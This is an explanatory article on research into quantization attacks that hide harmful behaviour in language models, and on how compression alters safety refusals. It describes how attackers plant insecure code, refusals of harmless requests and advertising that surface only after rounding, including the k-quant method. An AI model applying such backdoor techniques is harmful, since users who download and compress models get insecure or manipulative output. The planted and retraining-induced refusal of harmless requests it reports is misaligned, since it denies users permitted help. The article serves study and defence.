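In three of the four models, the attacked version was more secure than the original at full precision. An attacker could advertise this improvement, and anyone who tested the model without quantizing it would confirm it. With StarCoder-3b, a user who loaded the model with LLM.int8() would get secure code 2.8% of the time instead of 82.6%.

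Ordinary rounding had a much smaller effect. The original StarCoder-3b fell from 70.5% to 69.7% under LLM.int8(), and the original Phi-2 from 78.2% to 74.2%. The largest drop among the unattacked models was 11 points, for StarCoder-1b in FP4.

These figures cover only the four kinds of flaw in the training data, so they do not measure how often the attacked models would make other security mistakes.

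The researchers also tested whether the ranges were necessary by repeating the attack on StarCoder-1b with the weights free to move in step 3. The security gap between the full-precision and quantized versions disappeared because the retraining had repaired both. With the ranges in place, the gap was at least 53 points for every quantization method, and the retraining took 1 hour 24 minutes, compared with 1 hour 6 minutes without them. Adding Ma and colleagues' penalty widened the gap by less than four points and took more than 41 hours.

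### Unwanted refusals and advertising

The other two tests used general-purpose models. Egashira and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless requests with a plausible reason in one test, and to mention McDonald's in the other. They gave the models 1,500 ordinary instructions in each test and used GPT-4 to identify the refusals. The table shows the percentage of replies with the planted behaviour.

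| Planted behaviour | Attacked model | Full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Phi-2 | 0.67 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| Refusing harmless requests | Gemma-2b | 0.73 | 25.9 | 39.1 | 30.5 |
| Naming McDonald's | Phi-2 | 0.13 | 43.4 | 35.7 | 45.3 |
| Naming McDonald's | Gemma-2b | 0.13 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 65.9 |
| Naming McDonald's | Phi-3-mini | 0.27 | 72.3 | 46.7 | 51.2 |

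Phi-3-mini's safety training did not prevent the attack. This isn't surprising, since the attacker retrains the model after that training.

A user would probably notice if half of an assistant's replies mentioned a restaurant chain. Staff at the printer company would also notice if the assistant refused a quarter of their questions, although they might blame an overcautious model. Insecure code is harder to spot because it can work as intended until someone exploits the flaw.

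The success rates also depend on the training method, so they are not an upper limit. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), Song, Xu and colleagues used the same ranges with a different training objective and got an advertisement into 92.4% of replies.

### What ordinary benchmarks showed

The harmful behavior was hard to detect from standard test scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original Phi-2 scored 56.8. The version built to write insecure code when quantized scored 53.8 at full precision and between 49.2 and 51.1 after quantization. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the attacked StarCoder-3b scored slightly higher than the original at full precision and about the same when quantized.

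Phi-2's HumanEval scores did give a clue to the attack. The attacked model fell from 48.7 at full precision to 41.5 in NF4, while the original rose slightly, from 51.3 to 51.8. But a user who had only the attacked model could easily attribute the drop to compression. HumanEval also checks only whether a program works, not whether it is safe, so the score would not have shown what was wrong.

The attack took little time on data-centre hardware. For a model with 3 billion weights, planting the insecure-code behaviour took about an hour and hiding it took about two. Each stage took about ten minutes for the refusals and half an hour for the advertising. Calculating the ranges took less than a minute for LLM.int8() and about half an hour for each 4-bit format.

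### Why larger weights give an attacker more room

The limits in the formula are multiples of the scale, so a block with a larger maximum weight has wider ranges. If the largest weight in the example were 1.60 instead of 0.80, the range around zero would double, from ±0.133 to ±0.267. The other weights in the block could then move twice as far without changing the quantized model.

Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder-1b, and its ranges were almost twice as wide. Egashira and colleagues used this to explain why Phi-2 also showed the larger contrast in code security between full precision and the worst quantized version, 80.1 points compared with 56.3. They suggested that hubs could estimate how vulnerable a model is by looking at its weights, and that training methods that keep weights small might make a model more resistant.

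The arithmetic is sound, but comparing Phi-2 with StarCoder-1b is weak evidence that weight size caused the difference, because the models also differ in parameter count and training data. StarCoder-3b, from the same family as StarCoder-1b, had a contrast of almost 80 points. The researchers did not test whether training a model with smaller weights would protect it.

### Adding noise before rounding

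The attack depends on weights staying inside their ranges, so a user can try to disrupt it by adding a small random number to each weight before quantizing. In a block whose largest weight is 0.25, for example, neighbouring 8-bit values are about 0.002 apart, so a random change of around 0.001 will often push a weight into the next range. The quantized model is then no longer the one the attacker prepared, and it should behave more like the harmless full-precision model.

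Adding noise to the weights had given mixed results in tests on image classifiers. Ma and colleagues found that a little noise disabled their backdoor, even though it changed almost none of the rounded values by more than one step. More noise brought the backdoor back by undoing the retraining that had hidden it, and with still more, the classifier began to fail. When Hong and colleagues added noise about as large as the rounding errors, their backdoor still worked about 99% of the time after quantization. This may be because they had trained it to work at several levels of rounding, so it did not depend on one exact set of rounded weights. Training the whole model further on a small part of the original data removed their attacks, but users often have neither the data nor the computing power to do this.

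Egashira and colleagues were the first to test noise on an attacked language model, using the insecure-code version of Phi-2 and LLM.int8(). The noise level in the table is the standard deviation of the random changes, which is their typical size.

| Noise | Secure code, full precision (%) | Secure code, 8-bit (%) | HumanEval, full precision | HumanEval, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
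| 0.0001 | 97.9 | 32.6 | 48.8 | 47.0 |
| 0.001 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 9.8 | 13.8 |

Noise of 0.001 raised the share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% and improved the quantized model's programming score. Noise of 0.0001 was too weak. At 0.01, almost all the code was free of the four flaws, but the model had lost most of its ability to program.

The useful amount of noise therefore fell within a fairly narrow range, and a user would not know that range in advance for another model. The test covered only one model, one planted behaviour and one quantization method. Egashira and colleagues also warned that noise might have effects that benchmarks do not show.

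Later results support that caution. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) reports that noise of 0.001 almost eliminated the planted brand name from 4-bit versions of Gemma-2b. But in 4-bit versions of StarCoder-1b, it raised the share of secure code to only 64–67%, compared with 77–80% at full precision.

Another defence is to change the rounding rule, since the attacker's ranges are based on rounding every weight to the nearest allowed value. *Nearest Is Not Dearest* (Li, 2024) presents a defence that does this for image classifiers by rounding selected weights the other way.

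### Which models and methods the tests covered

The largest model that Egashira and colleagues attacked had 7 billion weights. They lacked the computing power to try models with around 70 billion, so they did not test how well the attack works at that size. The range formula does not depend on the number of weights, but retraining a larger model takes more computing power.

The guarantee applies only when the user's software rounds exactly as the attacker expected. The researchers calculated the 4-bit ranges with the same functions that users would run, to avoid small differences in rounding. A user who chose a quantization method other than the three targeted could get a different quantized model, which might or might not be harmful.

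Their main advice was to test a model after quantizing it, much as Tian and colleagues had recommended three years earlier. They also asked hubs to check whether models uploaded at full precision become harmful when quantized. They wrote that popular hubs did no thorough checks of this kind at the time. These tests need to cover the harmful behaviour itself, because an attacked model can pass a programming benchmark even when most of the code it writes is insecure.

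The study also left out methods that optimise the rounding, such as GPTQ, AWQ and the K types used in GGUF files. With these methods, an attacker cannot simply read the ranges off a fixed list of allowed values. In the K types, for example, changing one weight can alter the scale and offset of its whole group, and so how the other weights round. It was therefore unclear whether the popular ready-made GGUF files were at risk. According to Egashira and colleagues, nobody had attacked such methods before their 2025 paper *Mind the Gap*, which did so by estimating the ranges from observed rounding errors.

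## 2024 to 2026: how ordinary compression changes refusals

Compression can change how a model handles harmful requests even when nobody has tampered with it. Chat models learn to refuse such requests in safety training, and developers usually test the models at full precision. Quantization then changes almost every weight. The common methods try to keep the weights, or the output of each layer, close to the original, but none includes a test of whether the model still refuses the same requests. Researchers who tested this got conflicting results. Some found 4-bit models that refused far less often than the originals, others found almost no change, and a few models refused more.

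### Audits with conflicting results

Studies before 2026 had already produced mixed results. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Junyuan Hong and colleagues tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) report in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* that Hong and colleagues found moderate quantization largely harmless. In 2025, Kharinaev and colleagues compared 66 quantized variants. Kaya (2026) reports in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that they found no method that was consistently the safest.

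The 2026 studies did not settle how compression changes refusals. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 313 harmful requests at 16 bits, 8 bits (LLM.int8()) and 4 bits (NF4). No model's refusal rate changed by more than 3.5 percentage points. At 4 bits, no model's refusal rate fell, and the share of harmful replies did not rise. However, two of the models refused none of the requests even at full precision, so only four could have shown a loss of refusals.

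Abbas and colleagues used the same two methods on eight smaller models, each with fewer than 2 billion weights, and got a less reassuring result. With NF4, four of the eight refused significantly fewer of 520 harmful requests, and none refused significantly more. SmolLM2-1.7B had the largest drop in refusal rate, at 18.5 percentage points. At 8 bits, however, its refusal rate was 10.2 points higher than the original's.

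### Nine builds that wrote well and refused less

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger losses. The study examined a common shortcut, in which a developer checks that a compressed model still writes well and takes this as a sign that it is still safe. Kadadekar ran the same writing, knowledge and safety tests on 51 combinations of model and format. These covered six models of up to about 7 billion weights, in GGUF at several levels of precision and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ.

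The main quality measure was BERTScore, which estimates how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer. Kadadekar labelled a build a "hidden danger" if its quality improved or stayed within two points of the baseline while its refusal rate fell by at least ten points. Nine builds met this definition.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
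| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ builds, out of only 11 such builds in the study. Two more of the 11, both made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so a quality check would have caught them.

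The GGUF builds did much better. A language model, Gemma 3 12B, also classified each reply as a refusal or not. The table shows the largest change by this measure for any build in each format.

| Format | Largest change in the judge's refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 16.4 |
| GPTQ | 51.4 |
| AWQ | 56.8 |

One of the six Q4_K_M builds still failed Kadadekar's overall safety check, which combined several tests. The small changes in refusals therefore don't justify treating the format as safe without testing.

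A developer could not make quality scores a reliable substitute for safety tests by setting a stricter quality threshold. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, the two measures tended to rise together in some models and move in opposite directions in others. BERTScore, for example, rose with the refusal rate in three models and fell as the refusal rate rose in the other three.

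The exact size of the losses is less certain. The figures in the first table seem to come from a rule that looks for refusal phrases, and the judge's labels sometimes gave very different results. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B, the two refusal rates differed by 65 points. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Llama build in that format would not have met the ten-point threshold. The largest AWQ and GPTQ changes are better supported, because the judge's labels also show changes of more than 50 points in both formats. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled 11,470 of the replies, and its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them. All nine builds stayed on the list under its labels. No human checked the labels.

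Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama but used different software for AWQ and GPTQ, which also weakens the comparison between formats. Programs can format the same request differently, and this can affect refusals. The quality score of Llama 3.2 1B rose by more than eight points, which is suspicious because rounding a model's weights would not normally make it write better. The tests used only single requests in English.

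### Errors in counting refusals

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count refusals. Many studies search replies for phrases such as "I cannot". Abbas and colleagues had two people label 100 replies and compared the labels with a typical phrase detector's. On the harmful requests, the detector found only a third of the refusals. It missed some because one model family wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe that was not on its list, and others because they began after a long preamble, beyond the 200 characters it searched. The sample deliberately included 20 replies with these two problems, and among the rest the detector found 60% of refusals. A corrected version found 80% over the whole sample.

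Missing some refusals does not necessarily spoil a comparison between two versions of a model. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the detector finds, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is then

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Suppose the detector never mistakes another reply for a refusal and finds 80% of refusals both before and after quantization. If the true refusal rate falls by 10 points, the measured rate falls by 8, which is too small but in the right direction. Now suppose the true rate stays at 80%, but quantization changes the wording of refusals, so the detector finds 70% of them instead of 90%. The measured rate falls from 72% to 56%, and the study would report a 16-point drop even though the model refused just as often as before.

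Abbas and colleagues used the human labels to correct for such errors and estimated that NF4 raised harmful compliance by an average of 2.6 points across their eight models. The improved phrase detector had shown a 4.7-point drop in refusals. The corrected estimate is rough because the two annotators often disagreed before they settled on final labels.

Prosvirnin and colleagues found a more extreme case in a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The model answered every harmful request by pointing out that it was illegal and then offering an alternative, but their phrase detector recorded a refusal rate of zero.

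### Why one changed answer proves little

Demonstrations of the danger often use a single prompt that the original model refuses and the compressed model answers. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives one such example, a request for a phishing email. Kaya's results show why a single example is weak evidence.

Before testing any 4-bit models, Kaya measured how often answers change for reasons that should not matter. Each model always chose the most probable next token, and running the same full-precision weights twice gave identical text. An 8-bit build gave almost the same probabilities as the original on a set of reference texts, yet 65% to 93% of its replies differed. A language model then judged whether each reply complied with the harmful request. Its verdict differed between the original and the 8-bit build for 9.6% of prompts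 with Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% with Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% with Qwen3-4B.

The overall rates changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points because nearly as many replies became compliant as became non-compliant. When two possible next tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply follows from the new token. When the model is close to the boundary between refusing and complying, this can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

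Most chatbots also choose their tokens partly at random. With this sampling on, two runs of the same full-precision Llama-3.2-3B got different verdicts on 18.9% of prompts. A full-precision run and a 4-bit run differed only slightly more often, on 19.4%. Abbas and colleagues found that replies from models quantized with LLM.int8() depend on which other prompts share the batch. In each of six models, rearranging the batches changed at least 57% as many answers as quantizing the model did.

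These results affect how to interpret the findings of Li and colleagues, who gave 100 harmful prompts to six models and reported that 2 to 10% went from refused to answered under NF4. From this they concluded that compression systematically weakens safety. They also reported the total share of prompts whose outcome changed, so subtracting the first figure from the total gives the share that went from answered to refused.

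| Model | Refused, then answered (%) | Answered, then refused (%) | Net change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Only one of the six models refused less often overall. The net figures are uncertain because the detector counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, including full answers with a warning attached.

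### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya compared three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with 4-bit versions made using the default settings of mlx-lm, a tool for Apple computers. Kaya registered the main tests and the rules for interpreting them before collecting the data.

Kaya ran two kinds of test on the models. In the forced start, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. This shows how easily a model stops refusing once its reply has begun to comply. In the free start, the models wrote their own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past safety training.

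| Change at 4 bits (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies after a forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance with jailbreaks after a free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Two of these changes were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of forced starts, up from 18.0%, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Neither model's 8-bit build changed significantly in the same test.

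The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the original, so the drop in that model does not mean that quantization made it better at recognising harm. This change could lead a company's support assistant to turn away customers whose questions are oddly phrased.

Tests of Qwen3-4B show that a first result can mislead. On an initial set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the model's 4-bit build complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

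The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift depends on who labels the replies. Kaya also labeled 800 replies from the forced start without knowing which build had produced them. By these labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply. Kaya counted these as harmful, while the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself.

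### Testing the rounding error

Shifts like these have two possible explanations. Refusals might be fragile in a way that depends only on the model, so that any disturbance of a certain size pushes the model in the same direction, or the direction might depend on the particular errors that rounding introduces. Kaya distinguished between these explanations by disturbing the weights as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns.

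The rounding error E is the restored weight minus the original weight W, so the quantized model has the weights W + E. In the earlier rounding example, the block 0.80, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.05 was restored to 0.80, −0.27, 0 and 0, so its errors are 0, 0.04, −0.12 and −0.05. The table shows what the different versions would do to this block.

| Version | How it is made | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
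| Quantized | W + E | 0.80, −0.27, 0, 0 |
| Mirrored | W − E | 0.80, −0.35, 0.24, 0.10 |
| Shuffled | The same errors in a different order | 0.68, −0.31, 0.07, 0.09 |
| Half size | W + ½E | 0.80, −0.29, 0.06, 0.03 |
| Double size | W + 2E | 0.80, −0.23, −0.12, −0.05 |

Kaya also made versions of the models with random noise of the same overall size as the rounding error, then used them to repeat the two tests in which quantization had caused a significant shift.

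| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three versions with random noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

There is good evidence that the specific rounding error, not just its size, decides which way a build moves. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the direction of the shift, and halving or doubling the error roughly halved or doubled its effect. The six shuffled and random versions produced average shifts close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. If only the size of the error mattered, the mirrored, shuffled and random versions should all have pushed each model the same way as real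 quantization.

The case is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three shuffled versions reduced compliance, on average by about half of the real shift, so part of the effect may not depend on where each error falls. Six random versions per model also give only a rough idea of the shifts that chance can produce. Neither mirrored version on its own differed significantly from the original model, although both differed clearly from the real 4-bit build.

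Different 4-bit formats affected the same model differently, as expected if the rounding error decides the direction of the change. AWQ made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to continue a harmful reply, by 4.8 points, but left Llama-3.2-3B almost unchanged. MXFP4 had no clear effect on whether Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies, but reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks by 16 points. A Q4_K_M build made with llama.cpp did not significantly change either model, which fits Kadadekar's results for that format. Kaya also ran the full-precision models in both mlx-lm and llama.cpp and found no significant difference between the two programs, so the software is unlikely to explain the different results.

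The two studies conflict on Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds had refusal rates more than 20 points below the baseline. Kaya's AWQ build showed no clear change, and the GPTQ build's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was 5.2 points lower. The studies used different prompts and quantization software, so both results may be correct for the builds tested.

Kaya's results also support Kadadekar's warning about quality scores. Kaya measured quality by the probability that a build assigned to the original model's harmless replies. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least quality of the three models by this measure, even though it had the largest shift in the free start. The version with half the rounding error already complied with 5.8 points fewer jailbreak prompts, but an ordinary check would probably miss its change in quality.

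The study covers only three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, and one person supplied all the human labels. Every result except the forced-start comparison relies on the judge, which missed many harmful replies where Kaya could check it. The Q4_K_M builds used no importance matrix, so files made with one could behave differently.

### Refusals after pruning

Pruning reduced refusals more, and more consistently, in the models tested. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, choosing the layers that least changed the signal passing through them. The models refused 66 to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning and 29 to 51% afterward.

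The pruned models refused less often, but they had also lost nearly all their ability to solve maths problems or call tools correctly, and some could rarely produce well-formed output. The researchers counted refusals by their wording and did not judge whether the other replies were harmful. Some of the drop in refusals may therefore reflect useless text rather than a greater willingness to help.

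Dhoka and colleagues then retrained each pruned model on replies that the original had written. After training on a million tokens spread evenly over six kinds of task, including refusals, the models recovered at least 96% of their original safety score. That score is the average of how often a model refuses unsafe prompts and how often it answers harmless ones, so it can hide a large change in either rate. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones, for a score of 73%. A version retrained without any safety examples refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, for a score of 72%.

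Retraining with safety examples can bring back a model's habit of refusing harmless prompts. After the evenly spread training, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of them, more than the original model did. It still refused 52% when trained for more than four times as long.

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) separated refusals from broken output. They tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images, on 420 harmful inputs, each paired with a harmless one. They removed individual weights with Wanda, a pruning method that considers signal strength as well as weight size. A language model then sorted the replies into three groups.

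| Version | Coherent refusal (%) | Incoherent reply (%) | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| 10% of weights removed | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 |
| 20% removed | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 |
| 30% removed | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% removed | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| NF4, 4 bits | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

Coherent refusals fell slowly at first and then sharply between 30% and 50%. Harmful compliance also fell over that range, because more than a fifth of the replies no longer made sense. The model would therefore have seemed dangerous if judged only by its refusals, but slightly safer if judged only by its harmful replies. The original model already complied with most of the harmful inputs, so the experiment is limited evidence of how compression would affect a model with strong refusals.

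Light pruning without retraining had mixed effects on text models. Li and colleagues set the smallest 20% of weights to zero in six models and tested each with only 100 prompts. Depending on the model, between 2% and 14% of prompts went from refused to answered. Others went from answered to refused, so the net change in refusals ranged from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of three.

### Methods meant to preserve refusals

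Several research groups have designed compression or repair methods that take refusals into account. Q-resafe (Chen and colleagues, 2025) patches the safety behaviour of an already quantized model. Wee and colleagues (2025) added an alignment term to the quantization method's objective. Q-realign (Tan and colleagues, 2026) combines quantization with a new round of safety alignment. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes giving special protection to the weights that matter most for fairness and safety.

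The audits described above do not show how well any of these methods work. Kadadekar cites two of the methods as responses to the problem but did not test them, and the other audits used standard methods. The audits do offer some evidence on whether refusals depend on a few weights, which is the assumption behind protecting critical weights.

The evidence is mixed on whether developers can preserve refusals by protecting specific parts of a model. Kadadekar identified neurons that reacted much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, and found that they received 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others. This would be a reason to protect them, but the ratio was about the same in builds that kept their refusals as in builds that lost them. When Elluru and colleagues pruned only the 30 parts of LLaVA that had seemed most important for refusals, the model gave coherent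 refusals 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% when they pruned 30 parts chosen at random. In that model, at least, refusals did not depend on a small set of parts that a developer could protect.

Examining a build's internal signals has not reliably revealed lost refusals either. Earlier research had found that a single direction in these signals largely controls whether a model refuses. Kadadekar found this direction almost unchanged in every quantized build examined, including those that refused far less. Kaya found that quantization moved the signals along this direction towards compliance in Qwen2.5-3B, but they moved nearly as far in several other versions that did not become more compliant.

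The retraining by Dhoka and colleagues is the clearest success among these studies. It also shows that a developer would have to check for refusals of harmless requests, which a method can bring back along with refusals of harmful ones.

### Comparing a build with its original

A developer can test a compressed build by running the same prompts through it and the full-precision model and comparing the results. The printer company could prepare one set of harmful requests and another of ordinary customer questions, some of them angry or oddly worded. If the full-precision model does not fit on the company's laptops, the company can run it on a rented machine.

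In Kaya's free-start test, Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit build got different verdicts on 67 of the 400 prompts. Only the original complied in 54 cases, and only the 4-bit build complied in 13. The useful figure is the net drop in compliance, which is (54 − 13) ÷ 400, or about 10 percentage points. If quantization had no overall effect, the 67 changes should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 54 to 13 would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

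Small sets of prompts can miss a real shift. If d is the share of prompts whose verdict changes and n is the number of prompts, the 95% margin of error for the shift is roughly 1.96 × √(d/n). At the rate of change in Kaya's test, the margin is about 4 points with 400 prompts and about 8 points with 100. An 8-bit build is a useful third version to test because it shows how many answers change when the model has barely been altered. It is also the safer choice where memory allows. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction, but Abbas and colleagues found a 10-point change in the 8-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B, so 8-bit builds need testing too.

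Someone should read a sample of the replies, especially those whose verdict changed, to check whether the scoring method correctly distinguished refusals from warnings and nonsense. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the safety test after every change to the model, then either accepting the result, adjusting the settings or going back to the earlier version.

The test should use the same file, engine and settings that the company's staff will use. A result for one publisher's Q4_K_M file may not hold for another's, because the two files are rarely identical. Some engines can also save memory while running by using fewer bits to store their cache of intermediate results from the conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how this affected refusals of 320 harmful prompts. With a 4-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.0% of them, almost the same as the original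 65.3%. With a 2-bit cache, it refused 34.7%, and Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%. The model files had not changed, so testing them with an uncompressed cache would not have revealed these drops.

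## 2025 and 2026: attacks on GGUF files and pruning, and the repairs

The attack that Egashira and colleagues published in 2024 relied on simple rounding rules, which let an attacker calculate exactly how far each weight could move without changing the quantized model. That calculation is not feasible for k-quants, the K types that most publishers of GGUF files use, because the quantization tool fits its scale to a whole group of weights at once. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira and colleagues, showed that an attacker can still target k-quants by using approximate ranges. At the time, Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 k-quant models.

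### How k-quants choose a scale

For each group of 16 or 32 weights in a superblock, the quantization tool looks for the scale s and offset m that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − (s qᵢ + m))²

Here xᵢ is an original weight, qᵢ is its whole-number code, and s qᵢ + m is the restored weight. wᵢ is the weight's importance, which in Q2_K, for example, is normally xᵢ². The 3-bit and 6-bit types leave out the offset m.

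If the codes are fixed, finding s and m means fitting a straight line to a set of points, which can be done with a standard formula. But a new scale can change the codes, so the tool repeats the fit for several slightly different scales.

The earlier block of 0.80, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.05 shows the effect. If it has 2-bit codes from 0 to 3 and all four weights are equally important, the codes are 3, 0, 1 and 1 in every row of this table.

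| Stage | Scale | Offset | Restored weights | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values spread evenly from lowest weight to highest | 0.370 | −0.310 | 0.80, −0.31, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.0037 |
| Best line for the same codes | 0.367 | −0.294 | 0.81, −0.29, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.0030 |
| Best line after 0.12 changes to 0.20 | 0.363 | −0.269 | 0.82, −0.27, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.0153 |

In the last row, changing one weight altered the restored values of all four. Under a fixed rule, a weight could move anywhere within its range without affecting the others. K-quants add another dependency between weights because they also round the scales and offsets, using values shared by the whole superblock. An attacker therefore can't specify a safe range for one weight without knowing how every other weight in the group will change.

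### Using the rounding error as a range

As in their earlier attack, Egashira and colleagues trained a harmful model and then retrained it to look harmless at full precision. They changed only how they found the range in which each weight may move, which now runs from the weight's current value to its restored value. In the second row of the table, 0.12 is restored as 0.07, so that weight may only fall, and no further than 0.07. The weight 0.05 is also restored as 0.07, so it may only rise, and no further than 0.07.

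Moving a weight towards its restored value reduces the rounding error, so the tool will usually give it the same code as before. The code can still change if the tool chooses a slightly different scale. To keep the scales steady, the researchers froze the highest and lowest weights in each group, along with every group that determined the superblock's shared values. This left about 75–82% of the weights free to move.

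The freezing was essential. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B and Q4_K_M, a model trained to mention McDonald's did so in 78.1% of its quantized replies when the researchers froze both sets of weights, compared with 4.7% when all the weights could change.

For LLM.int8() and NF4, where the exact ranges are known, the approximate ranges were only about a quarter to a third as wide. This made the harm harder to hide, but not enough to stop the attack. In a version of Qwen2.5-3B built to write insecure code under LLM.int8(), the full-precision model wrote secure code 73.5% of the time with approximate ranges and 87.9% with exact ones. The original model did so 69.3% of the time.

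Attacking several formats at once can also leave a weight no room to move. If one format restores 0.12 as 0.10 and another as 0.14, the allowed ranges (0.10 to 0.12 and 0.12 to 0.14) meet only at 0.12. The researchers therefore widened the narrower ranges in one or both directions, assuming that a weight with a small rounding error has room on either side. A single attacked model could then work in nine formats.

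They tested Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The table gives the results for Llama, with a separate attacked model for each behaviour.

| Version | Code without the planted flaws (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Replies naming McDonald's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Attacked, full precision | 100.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
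| Q2_K | 23.1 | 26.6 | 25.1 |
| Q3_K_S | 11.3 | 21.1 | 23.9 |
| Q3_K_M | 27.3 | 24.6 | 57.9 |
| Q3_K_L | 25.0 | 31.7 | 62.1 |
| Q4_K_S | 44.4 | 24.0 | 79.1 |
| Q4_K_M | 36.1 | 23.4 | 77.1 |
| Q5_K_S | 36.7 | 22.6 | 85.9 |
| Q5_K_M | 32.6 | 22.1 | 82.7 |
| Q6_K | 30.8 | 23.5 | 55.9 |

The largest gaps between the attacked model at full precision and after quantization were 88.7 points for insecure code, 85.0 for the brand name and 30.1 for refusals, each in a different format. All three attacks worked even in Q6_K, the format that stays closest to the original weights. Targeting a single format could make an attack stronger. A model built only for Q4_K_M wrote secure code 20.0% of the time in that format, compared with 36.1% for the model that targeted all nine formats.

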